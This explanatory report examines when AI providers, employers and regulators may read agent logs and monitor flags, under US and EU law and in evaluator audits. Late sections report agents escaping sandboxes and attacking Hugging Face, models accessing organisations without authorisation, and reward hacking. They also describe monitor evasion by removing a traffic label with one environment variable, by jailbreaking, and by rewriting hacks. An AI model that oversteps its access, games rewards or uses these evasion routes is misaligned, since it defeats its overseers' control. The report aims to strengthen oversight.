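In the million-session example, only 45 of the 145 sessions that showed both signals were prohibited. If the provider suspended the customer behind each of these sessions without reading anything, about two-thirds of the suspensions would be mistakes. A reviewer could correct many of these mistakes by reading the transcripts, but under OpenAI's system, reviewers at OpenAI can read them only if the customer shares them.

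An innocent customer, such as a law firm, might be able to clear itself only by showing OpenAI a client's privileged documents. The firm may not be allowed to share them, so if an appeal requires content, it has to choose between its duty to the client and its access to the model. When OpenAI previewed the system in August, The Indian Express noted that the company had given few details about how it would handle false positives. OpenAI pointed only to the appeal process.

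A customer might also alter a transcript before sharing it. The provider could detect this by keeping a fingerprint of each conversation, mixed with a random number so that nobody could work out the text by guessing. If the shared transcript produced the same fingerprint, the provider would know it was unaltered. The customer could still leave out other conversations that would change how the transcript is understood, so the alert should identify all the sessions that contributed to the flag.

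Normally, a provider's staff can read conversations that were wrongly flagged, work out why, and use them to improve the monitor. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't use EFS conversations to train its models or classifiers. This protects customers, but makes Anthropic more dependent on them to report mistakes.

Those reports may be biased. Suppose that out of 100 flags, 20 come from stolen keys, 10 come from customers' own violations and 70 are false alarms. If customers report the stolen keys but deny their own violations, Anthropic will think that 20% of its flags are correct when the true figure is 30%. It might then adjust the monitor to ignore the kinds of violations that customers deny.

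Synthetic attacks can reveal what the monitor misses, but they help less with reducing false alarms. For that, the provider would have to invent realistic examples of legal, medical and banking work that it has never seen. Some customers might donate conversations that the monitor flagged by mistake, but customers with the most sensitive work are probably the least likely to do so, and the provider has the fewest examples of that work.

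## What does the law let a provider or employer read?

The law restricts access to an AI agent's logs mainly because of what people put in them, such as private messages, personal details and trade secrets. No privacy law protects the agent itself from inspection, so a developer that runs its own agent on invented tasks can read the whole transcript. The same agent's logs are far more sensitive when it works through an employee's mailbox or a customer's contracts.

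In the United States, two statutes set the main federal limits on reading communications. Broadly, the Wiretap Act covers communications in transit, and the Stored Communications Act covers those a service stores. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act and extended the Wiretap Act to computer messages in 1986, decades before companies sold access to language models. A provider's contracts can be stricter than the law, for example by promising zero data retention.

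### Capturing a conversation as it happens

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, an overview of both statutes, it is a federal crime to use a machine to capture other people's communications without court approval or the prior consent of at least one party. Offenders face up to five years in prison, and organisations face fines of up to $500,000.

The U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 2511* (2021) makes a separate exception for providers, whose staff may intercept messages when this is a "necessary incident" to running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. Intercepting messages to stop a customer from breaking into the provider's servers clearly qualifies. If the customer is using the model to attack somebody else, the provider would have to argue that enforcing its terms of use is one of the rights it may protect.

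Under this exception, a company that offers the public a "wire communication" service, meaning one that carries the human voice, may monitor at random only to check the quality of the service. This limit doesn't apply to typed conversations, but it might apply to spoken conversations with a chatbot if a court decided that an AI company provides that kind of service.

Consent is the other main exception, and under federal law one party's consent is enough. When someone writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI is arguably the other party, and a party can't eavesdrop on its own conversation. This is less clear when a business builds a customer service assistant on another company's model, because the customer may think only the business is listening. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google under California's wiretapping law because its AI had processed their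 calls. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could count as a third party if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did.

An employer can get its staff's consent through a monitoring policy. But an agent that reads an employee's mail also handles messages from outsiders who have not consented, and California and some other states require consent from everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it.

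The timing of a check may matter too. Courts have generally applied the Wiretap Act only to messages captured during transmission, so a monitor that reads old transcripts comes under the other statute. A probe that scores activations while the model is writing is harder to classify. It produces only a number, but the Act defines the contents of a communication as any information about its substance or meaning, so a high score for password theft arguably qualifies.

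### Reading stored messages and passing them on

The Stored Communications Act lets a provider read much more than it may disclose. Its ban on breaking into stored messages exempts the service that stores them, so if a provider had promised its customers nothing, the statute would place few limits on what its staff could open. But a provider serving the public may not reveal the contents of messages unless an exception applies. The table lists the exceptions most relevant to a flagged session. The text on FindLaw contains the wording of all but the first.

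| Ground for disclosure | Who may receive the content | Condition | Difficulty for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Anyone the consent covers | A sender or recipient agrees, or in some cases the subscriber | Accepting long terms of service may not be real agreement |
| Protecting the provider | Anyone who needs it for that purpose | Disclosure is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property | The victim is often somebody else |
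| Inadvertent discovery | Police | The provider came across the content inadvertently, and it appears to concern a crime | A monitor built to look for crimes does not find them inadvertently |
| Emergency | A government body | The provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | Data theft alone does not qualify |
| Child abuse report | The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) | The disclosure accompanies a report under the reporting law | Other crimes are not covered |

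The emergency rule permits disclosure but does not require it. If a reviewer opens a flagged session and finds that a customer has named a person, a poison and a date, the provider could send those messages to the police at once, but the rule would not cover the customer's unrelated conversations. The rule sets no numerical threshold. An honest mistake is lawful, which encourages providers to act quickly but leaves an innocent customer with little remedy. The U.S. Code (2010) has a similar exception for customer records, and requires the Attorney General to report to Congress each year the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received emergency disclosures.

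Customer records, such as names and connection times, have weaker protection than content. A provider may give them to anyone outside the government, but to the government only under exceptions like those in the table. The distinction between records and content roughly matches the one between a partial signal and a transcript, but a safety signal is hard to classify as either. It contains no text from the conversation, but its category can reveal the subject, so a court might treat it as content.

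Whether the Act applies to AI companies is unsettled. It covers services that let users send and receive communications, and services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot is more like the second kind. But the protection for the second kind can lapse if the customer has authorised the provider to use the content for anything besides storage and processing. Terms that let a company train models on conversations, or perhaps monitor conversations for misuse, could therefore weaken the customer's protection.

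An employer that runs an AI assistant only for its own staff isn't serving the public, so the restrictions on disclosure don't apply to it. It can also read what it stores on its own system. The exemption that allows this doesn't cover logging in to an employee's personal account with an outside AI service, because the employer doesn't store those messages.

### The duty to report child abuse images

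Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider that obtains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to NCMEC, which forwards reports to the police. The provider must then keep the material securely for a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report, and up to $1 million after that.

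The law does not require a provider to look for such material. This seems to give companies a perverse incentive not to scan, since a company that scanned nothing would rarely learn of anything it had to report. But a duty to scan everyone's files would strengthen the argument that companies search on the government's behalf, and the Fourth Amendment might then apply to the scans.

### When a private flag becomes a government search

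A company that searches its own servers for its own reasons does not violate the Fourth Amendment, because the amendment restricts only the government. Police1's *Is nongovernmental AI searching a private search?* quotes the Supreme Court's test for whether a private party has become the government's agent, which depends on how much the government took part. A search is private if a provider flags a session on its own and then reports it, but it is probably a government search if the police ask the provider to open a suspect's archive.

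The police may look again, without a warrant, at what a private party has already seen in a search. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), workers at a freight company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The agents needed no warrant to reopen the parcel because it was virtually certain that they would find nothing else of significance. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), someone who received a parcel of films by mistake read the descriptions on the boxes but could not make out the films. FBI agents then watched them on a projector, and the Supreme Court held that this went beyond the private search.

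American courts disagree about which case a software match resembles. Google's staff view suspected abuse images and record a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each one they confirm. The law doesn't always require human review before a report, so when a new upload has a matching hash, Google sometimes reports it without anyone opening the file.

In *United States v. William Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit ruled that a detective did not need a warrant to open two images sent through Gmail. EPIC's *United States v. Miller* describes how Google's system flagged the images and passed them on without human review. The court reasoned that a Google employee had already seen the same images in another file, and that hash matching was so accurate that the detective was virtually certain to learn nothing new.

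The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result on similar facts in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had reported four email attachments that none of its staff had opened, and a federal agent viewed them without a warrant. The court held that the agent learned much more than the match had revealed, because he could describe what the pictures showed. The court also considered it irrelevant that Google had once looked at someone else's copy.

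Two appeals courts added to the disagreement in 2026. Judge Thacker (2026), in *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers*, sided with *Wilson* for the Fourth Circuit. Google staff had opened 31 of the 156 matched files the company reported, and a detective then opened three of the others without a warrant. Four months later, Judge Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Richard Brillhart*, sided with *Miller* for the Eleventh Circuit. The Fifth Circuit also allows police to open matched files without a warrant, while the Second Circuit does not.

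Newsom rejects the comparison with the film boxes. A computer calculates a hash from the same ones and zeros that produce the picture, so the hash isn't a description that someone attached to the file. He also points out that a computer comparing hashes is less likely to confuse two images than a person is. Both arguments are persuasive if the question is whether two files are identical.

Hash matches don't show that the original reviewer classified the image correctly, which is Thacker's strongest point. Suppose 1% of Google's classifications were wrong and the errors were independent. Even with perfect matching, police who opened all 125 files would have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one lawful private image. The 1% rate is hypothetical, but the government in *Lowers* offered no evidence of the real one. Its lawyer cited odds of one in 9.2 quintillion that two files match by chance,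 but conceded that no expert had testified to this. That figure is also a poor guide if Google's system accepts near matches, as its affidavit suggested it might.

The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem. A match would usually help police get a warrant, and in *Lowers* they had time to ask for one because the files sat unopened for months. The court upheld Nico Lowers's conviction despite the violation, because the police had found the evidence against him much later, after several intervening events.

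### From matched files to flagged conversations

An AI monitor's flag gives police a much weaker basis for looking without a warrant than a hash match does. A hash match identifies a file that a person has already judged, whereas a monitor classifies a conversation that nobody has read. In the million-session example, even two signals together gave a probability of only 31%, far short of virtual certainty. *Miller* therefore gives little support to police who want to open a transcript merely because a classifier flagged it.

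In *State v. Gasper* (2026), the Wisconsin Supreme Court went further than *Miller* in one respect. Police1 reports that Snapchat's software matched a 16-second video that none of its employees had watched, and that the court rejected the argument that only a human can carry out a private search. But the video still matched known abuse material. Newsom expressly leaves open whether a private search needs any human involvement, because a Google employee had earlier reviewed the image in his case. Flags from AI monitors raise that question. Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026) reports that Wisconsin asked the US Supreme Court in June not to take up *Gasper*.

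If the provider's staff have read a flagged transcript, the police can usually read it too, as long as the provider may lawfully disclose it. That doesn't let them search the account's other sessions without a warrant. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one attachment, but NCMEC also opened the email and three other attachments. The Tenth Circuit, which treated NCMEC as part of the government, held that this went beyond AOL's search. So a provider that reports a crime should mark which parts of the record its staff have read, as Google does with files.

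In systems such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the provider's staff read no content, so there would be less provider review for the police to repeat. The police would normally have to ask the customer for the transcript or get a warrant.

### Do terms of service give up privacy?

Most AI companies say in their terms that they may review conversations for misuse. The government argued in *Lowers* that such a warning had reduced the user's privacy rights against the police. Thacker compares the user to a hotel guest, who expects a cleaner to come in but not a police search. A warning from the government itself has more effect. In an earlier Fourth Circuit case, *United States v. Simons* (2000), a government employer had told its staff it would audit their internet use, so an employee could not expect that use to be private. A public agency could presumably give the same warning about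 its AI agents.

The Seventh Circuit took a different view in May 2026. Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), who represent Adam Blocker, say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the court held he gave up his Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by accepting a provider's terms. Their account is therefore partisan. In October they asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

Their main argument relies on the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie*, published a few weeks after Blocker lost. The Court wrote that people don't give up their privacy just by doing ordinary things on a phone, and compared location records to emails and documents that a user reasonably regards as their own. An AI conversation seems at least as personal as an email. Before the ruling, Brown (2026) reported in *Who Owns Your Data?* that several civil liberties groups saw AI chat logs among the records at stake.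 But the decision concerned location data and did not settle the question for chat logs.

Courts could instead compare prompts to search queries. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS Hears the Next Big Fourth Amendment Fight Over Digital Location Data* (2026) describes *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches. That decision predates *Chatrie* and may not survive it.

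In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them. Police may still need a warrant to obtain a conversation that lacks this privilege.

### One flagged session under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader and covers almost any use a company makes of information about identifiable people. Suppose an accountant in Lyon, working alone, asks an AI agent to reorganise a client's payroll. The monitor flags the session as possible data theft. The transcript contains the names, salaries and sick leave of 60 employees who have never heard of the provider.

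The provider needs a legal basis for reading the transcript. The accountant's consent would not cover the 60 employees, so the provider would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". Its aim must be lawful, the monitoring must be necessary to achieve that aim, and the interests of the people affected must not outweigh it. The regulation's preamble mentions preventing fraud and protecting networks as suitable aims. The test resembles comparing p × B with C, but the provider must also consider the people in the transcript who have nothing to do with the suspicion.

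Mentions of sick leave raise a further problem because health data has extra protection, and legitimate interests alone don't justify using it. The provider would need another ground, such as a legal claim or a specific law, and it is unclear which one covers routine screening of everybody's conversations. Masking health details before a person reads the transcript would reduce the intrusion, but the masking software would still have to process them.

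Purpose limitation means the provider may use the data only for the reason it collected them, or for a compatible one. If it opened the session to investigate theft, it could not use the salaries for market research. Training a better monitor on the transcript is closer to the original purpose, but the provider should have told users about this.

Under the data minimisation rule, the reviewer should see only what the investigation requires. That might be the agent's file transfers and the instruction that led to them, with names and salaries hidden. If the transfers went to the client's own server, the provider could close the case without looking further. A related rule limits how long the provider may keep the data. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years, which would be hard to justify for a session that a reviewer had already cleared.

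Article 22 also gives the accountant a right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by software if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing access to a chatbot may be a minor annoyance for most people, but the accountant might lose clients. The article allows exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human review and contest the result. It protects only individuals, so a large firm could not rely on it if its account were suspended.

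A provider can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the monitor recommends. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a suspicion score. If the provider's staff can see only a safety signal, the accountant may have to reveal the payroll to get a meaningful human review.

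The court added a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A company must explain in an understandable way how it used someone's data to reach an automated result, and a formula alone is not enough. If the company says this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh that concern against the person's right to an explanation. A provider could therefore tell the accountant that a large night-time transfer triggered the flag, without publishing the thresholds an attacker would need to avoid.

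### Employees in an agent's log

An employer that monitors its AI agents also monitors the people who use them. A coding agent's log can show when an employee started work, which mistakes they asked it to fix, and whether they used it to write a job application. Under European law, an employer can rarely rely on employees' consent to read these logs, because they may feel unable to refuse.

The leading case on reading employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu had set up a messaging account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer recorded his messages for about a week and dismissed him for personal use, which its rules prohibited. The transcript ran to 45 pages and included intimate messages to his fiancée. The court held that Romania had failed to protect his private life, because its courts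 had not properly weighed his interests against the employer's. It said national courts should consider:

- whether the employer told the employee clearly, and in advance, that it might monitor communications and how;
- how much it monitored, for how long, how many people saw the results, and whether it read the content or only recorded the traffic;
- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be stronger for reading content;
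- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what consequences the monitoring had for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim;
- whether there were adequate safeguards, especially against reading content without prior notice.

These factors favour monitoring in stages. If an agent contacts an unknown server, the employer can check the address and the agent's commands before opening the employee's prompts. The factors also discourage using a safety log to discipline employees. If an employer opened a log to investigate an escaped agent, then dismissed someone over a job application it found there, it would have trouble showing that it had kept to its stated aim.

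Secret monitoring is sometimes lawful. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager had found monthly losses of about €8,000 to €25,000. He installed cameras and told staff about those at the exits but not those pointed at the tills. After ten days, the footage showed employees helping people steal goods, and the supermarket dismissed 14 of them. Five of those dismissed brought the case, and the court found no violation of their privacy. It accepted that a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, together with the size of the losses, could justify the secrecy, but said that the slightest suspicion would not be enough. It also considered that the cameras covered an area open to the public and that few people had watched the recordings.

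An employer with strong evidence that someone was using its agents to copy customer files might make a similar case for a short, secret review of the sessions that accessed those files. Its case would be weaker than the supermarket's, because prompts can be as private as Bărbulescu's messages and aren't typed in public view. A monitor's flag alone would rarely be enough, because many flags are false. Secretly recording everyone's sessions in case something turned up would be closer to acting on the slightest suspicion.

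The EU's AI Act may add further duties. Under the Act, AI systems are high-risk if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Once the rules for such systems apply, employers will have to tell workers before using one and keep any of its logs they control for at least six months. A monitor that only checks whether agents stay within their permissions may not count as high-risk, but it could if managers began using its flags to assess the employees who instructed the agents.

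## When may a regulator or outside inspector demand access?

An employer or provider usually holds the records already, but a regulator has to get them from the company it is investigating. The regulator may start with only a news report, a complaint or the company's own account of an incident.

Until August 2026, the European Commission could get access to frontier models only if companies agreed to provide it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it. The EU's AI Act now lets the Commission demand access through a series of increasingly intrusive steps.

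### From an alert to a fine

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's text of the Act, a panel of independent scientists may prompt the Office to act by sending a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. This standard resembles the reasonable suspicion that American police need to stop someone. The alert must set out facts and reasons, and Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires support from at least a simple majority of the panel. The AI Office can also take the later steps without an alert.

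The mildest of these powers is a request for information. *Article 91* lets the Commission ask for documents the Act already requires developers to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer, but it doesn't have to allege wrongdoing. This is easier to justify than a search without suspicion because the developer gathers the material itself, though that also means the Commission may not notice what the developer left out.

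Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can do this to check compliance only if it has found the information from Article 91 insufficient, but it can investigate a systemic risk without meeting that condition. This fits the threshold rule, since a regulator should not have to finish requesting information in writing while a serious danger continues. However, the Commission could avoid the condition by describing an ordinary compliance question as a systemic risk.

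The article mentions access through an API and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific, and allows for evaluators to get access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may also get every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission must specify the access in advance and keep it appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

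The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the developer might learn the test questions and train the model to pass. But such a log is the best evidence against an inspector who reads more than they should. The Commission could meet both concerns by keeping its own log, which a court could examine later, but the regulation doesn't require one.

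An evaluation under Article 92 is better for finding out what a model tends to do than what it did on a particular day. The AI Office could test whether a model tries to escape from a sandbox. To reconstruct an actual escape, it would need transcripts and network logs, which it would probably have to request under Article 91.

Under Article 78, officials may request only data that are strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. Outside experts who work for the Commission accept similar duties. A developer can object to an expert who isn't independent, and the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous year.

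Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a developer that refuses access for an evaluation up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The same limit applies to breaking the Act's other rules for these models, so a developer can't count on a smaller fine if it keeps the evaluators out.

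Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an urgent case, it can act sooner and temporarily keep a model off the market as a precaution, if it has found an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage.

### The first requests

The Commission used Article 91 within weeks of gaining the power. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

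The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer into thinking that answering is optional. In investigations of AI systems, a simple request is voluntary, although a false answer can lead to a fine. For the models those systems are built on, Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for refusing. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding.

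The Commission has not published a list of the companies that received information requests. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report from 14 October that both companies received them after the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had first judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on the Commission's questions to the two companies in late November. If the answers are also insufficient, the AI Office can move on to an evaluation.

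Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test, and most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model. If the exemption applies, the Commission could examine the models OpenAI sells but not the test in which its agents attacked another company.

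### Source code and business premises

The Act sets stricter conditions for access to the source code of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Under *Article 74*, a national authority must make a reasoned request for the code and meet two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have either exhausted the tests and audits it can do with the developer's data and documents or found them insufficient.

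If an authority suspects that a hiring system rejects older applicants, it could submit pairs of applications that differ only in age and compare the results. A clear difference might be enough evidence without anyone inspecting the code. If the results varied in a way the authority couldn't explain from the data or the documents, it would have a good case for seeing the code. Even then, the code might not explain the results, because the behaviour of a modern AI system depends largely on its weights, which this rule doesn't mention.

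Authorities can't make much use of this power yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July 2026 amendments, the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The same amendments let the AI Office enter buildings. *Article 75* puts it in charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, published on ai-act-law.eu, lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They may use what they collect only for the purposes of the Act. If a company keeps its research records in the United States, inspecting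 its Dublin office may not be enough to obtain them.

The AI Office can also order a company to retain data. This may be the most useful first step after an incident, and it should require little suspicion because it preserves logs without showing them to anyone.

The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a violation before it can open a formal investigation, but it may use its powers before opening one. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that any coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask why the AI Office suspects a violation but can't demand its file or decide whether the inspection is necessary.

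| Power | What the regulator needs first | Usable from |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk or a systemic-risk model, and a majority vote | 2 August 2026 |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need for the information to assess compliance | 2 August 2026 |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | 2 August 2026, with detailed rules from 10 August |
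| Fine for a model's developer (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent violation, after hearing the developer | 2 August 2026 |
| Inspection of premises (Article 75a) | A need connected with its enforcement tasks, and a judge's permission where national law requires it | 2 August 2026 |
| Source code of a high-risk system (Article 74) | Necessity, and milder checks exhausted or insufficient | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

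The confidentiality rules in Article 78 have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before most of the powers they restrict.

### What competition raids require

Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared a draft of the new inspection powers to those in competition law. Competition officials often start from indirect evidence, because companies that fix prices try to hide their agreement. Two companies that raise prices on the same day may be colluding, or they may be responding to the same increase in costs.

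The EU's courts require the European Commission to have sufficiently serious evidence of a suspected violation before it orders an inspection. The evidence doesn't have to prove the violation, but the Commission can't justify the inspection afterward by what its officials find.

The Court of Justice enforced this rule in March 2023. The Commission had ordered inspections of the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché in February 2017 because it suspected them of exchanging commercial information. Its evidence came largely from interviews with 13 suppliers. EU rules require the Commission to record such interviews, but its staff had only written summaries. A lower court had already annulled part of the inspection decisions. The Court of Justice annulled the rest because, without the interviews, the Commission lacked sufficiently serious evidence.

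The suppliers may well have told the truth, but the companies and the court had no proper record to check the Commission's summaries against. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it based an inspection on a monitor's flag and kept only the flag. To defend the inspection later, the regulator should also keep the underlying signal and whatever it knew at the time about the monitor's error rates.

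The courts also prevent the Commission from using one suspicion as a pretext for pursuing another. Before a raid on Deutsche Bahn in 2011, the Commission told its inspectors about a separate complaint that the inspection decision didn't cover. The inspectors found documents about that complaint, which the Commission used to order two more inspections. The Court of Justice annulled both in 2015. The Commission may open a new investigation if inspectors find evidence of another violation by chance, but it may not brief them beforehand to look for it.

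This limit would matter for AI because developers' records are relevant to many laws. The August requests covered both security and copyright. If the AI Office inspected a company over a suspected security failure, the same principle would prevent it from searching the training data for pirated books.

### Audits and embedded evaluators in the United States

Illinois and California rely on reports and audits by third parties. Charnock and colleagues describe Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. An annual audit requires no suspicion, so a developer can't avoid it by hiding suspicious activity. But because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor may be reluctant to criticise it. An audit can also confirm that a company followed its framework without showing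 that the framework was any good.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could help expose bad auditors, but it wouldn't entitle auditors to any access. A California law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, by default every three months. The state sees the developer's conclusions but not the logs behind them.

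In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give much deeper access to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. These commitments are voluntary, so the companies can decide whom to admit and when to end the arrangement, unless a contract or a law says otherwise.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that such evaluators examine how much activity a company's internal monitoring covers, how accurately it flags harmful behaviour, and what happens to the flags.

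Monitoring can miss activity for reasons an outsider would struggle to guess. METR's evaluator at Anthropic found that monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, removed the label and let an agent's traffic bypass the monitor. The monitor also missed calls by subagents, which do parts of the work an agent delegates.

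Such gaps may exist even when reported coverage is high. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator could pick actions at random from a separate record, such as network logs, and check whether the monitor had received them. If the monitor had received all 300 actions in a sample, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that coverage was at least 99%. This would work only if the separate record included the activity that the monitor missed.

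To measure accuracy, evaluators could try to fool the monitors. METR found that basic jailbreaks reliably worked on Anthropic's monitors, even when METR warned them about the attack. In Anthropic's own test, its training monitors reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly. When a model could rewrite the detected hacks repeatedly and read the monitor's reasoning after each attempt, about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hostile, but the result shows how much a monitor's accuracy can depend on what the monitored model knows.

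Evaluators could also check whether a company's monitors can read an agent's chain of thought. In METR's tests, this access raised the average detection rate from 52% to 80%. If a company reported the higher figure but used monitors that read only actions, outsiders would trust those monitors too much.

The last check is whether a correct flag reaches someone who can act on it in time. Anthropic has said it hasn't extensively evaluated the summaries and human review in its own system, and that it sometimes changes filters without measuring how many true cases they discard. METR's account of its pilot doesn't mention testing this step. An embedded evaluator could plant a realistic attack and measure the time from the first flag to a person's decision.

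Such work takes more than a short visit. METR and Redwood Research had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and the AI models that helped them read the records cost about $400,000 to run. The results can also become outdated within weeks, because developers keep changing their agents and monitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence and a detailed public report at least every quarter.

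They also recommend giving evaluators any additional information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. Usually, whoever wants access has to justify it. This reversal is reasonable for a developer's code and test results, because the developer is under scrutiny, but it is harder to defend for transcripts that contain users' conversations.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to control the published report and developers to have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. But they also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These might persuade more companies to take part, though a company would be most tempted to use one when the findings were bad.

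A voluntary system can also put companies that cooperate at a disadvantage. If evaluators find a serious failure, the company may face bad publicity and lawsuits that a competitor avoids by refusing access. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove this disadvantage.

### Inspections under arms treaties

Governments face a similar problem when one country suspects another of breaking an arms treaty. The accused country controls the site and may have unrelated military secrets there. Two treaties deal with this partly through their voting rules.

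The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member country request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote to stop it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, requires 30 of its council's 51 members to vote for an inspection, so abstaining helps the accused. Under the chemical weapons treaty, abstaining helps the accuser, because an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to block it. Like a more sensitive monitor, the chemical weapons rule allows more false alarms so that fewer violations are missed.

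Under the test-ban treaty, a request must also rely on data from the treaty's monitoring network, which detects earthquakes, sound waves and radioactive particles and gases, or on technical information that countries have lawfully collected themselves. A seismic signal may come from a bomb, an earthquake or a mining explosion. Inspectors begin with less intrusive methods, such as photographing the area, measuring radioactivity and listening for aftershocks. They can use more intrusive surveys later, but drilling requires a separate vote. If a request is frivolous or abusive, the council can make the country that made it pay and suspend that country's right to request inspections.

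Neither treaty gives inspectors unlimited access. Under "managed access", the inspected country can protect unrelated secrets as long as it tries to satisfy the inspectors' concerns another way. The chemical weapons treaty lets the country remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. An inspector can therefore learn that a sample contains no nerve agent without learning what else the factory makes. The country may also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of showing them every one.

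Even a rule that strongly favours inspection doesn't guarantee that anyone will request one. In the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years, no country requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments feared an embarrassing mistake or a retaliatory request.

### Can AI verification work in the same way?

Several proposals for international AI agreements borrow from these treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), considers remote sensing and energy monitoring, which need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, and inspections of data centres and AI developers, which need its consent. As in the test-ban treaty, signals detected from outside could justify an inspection.

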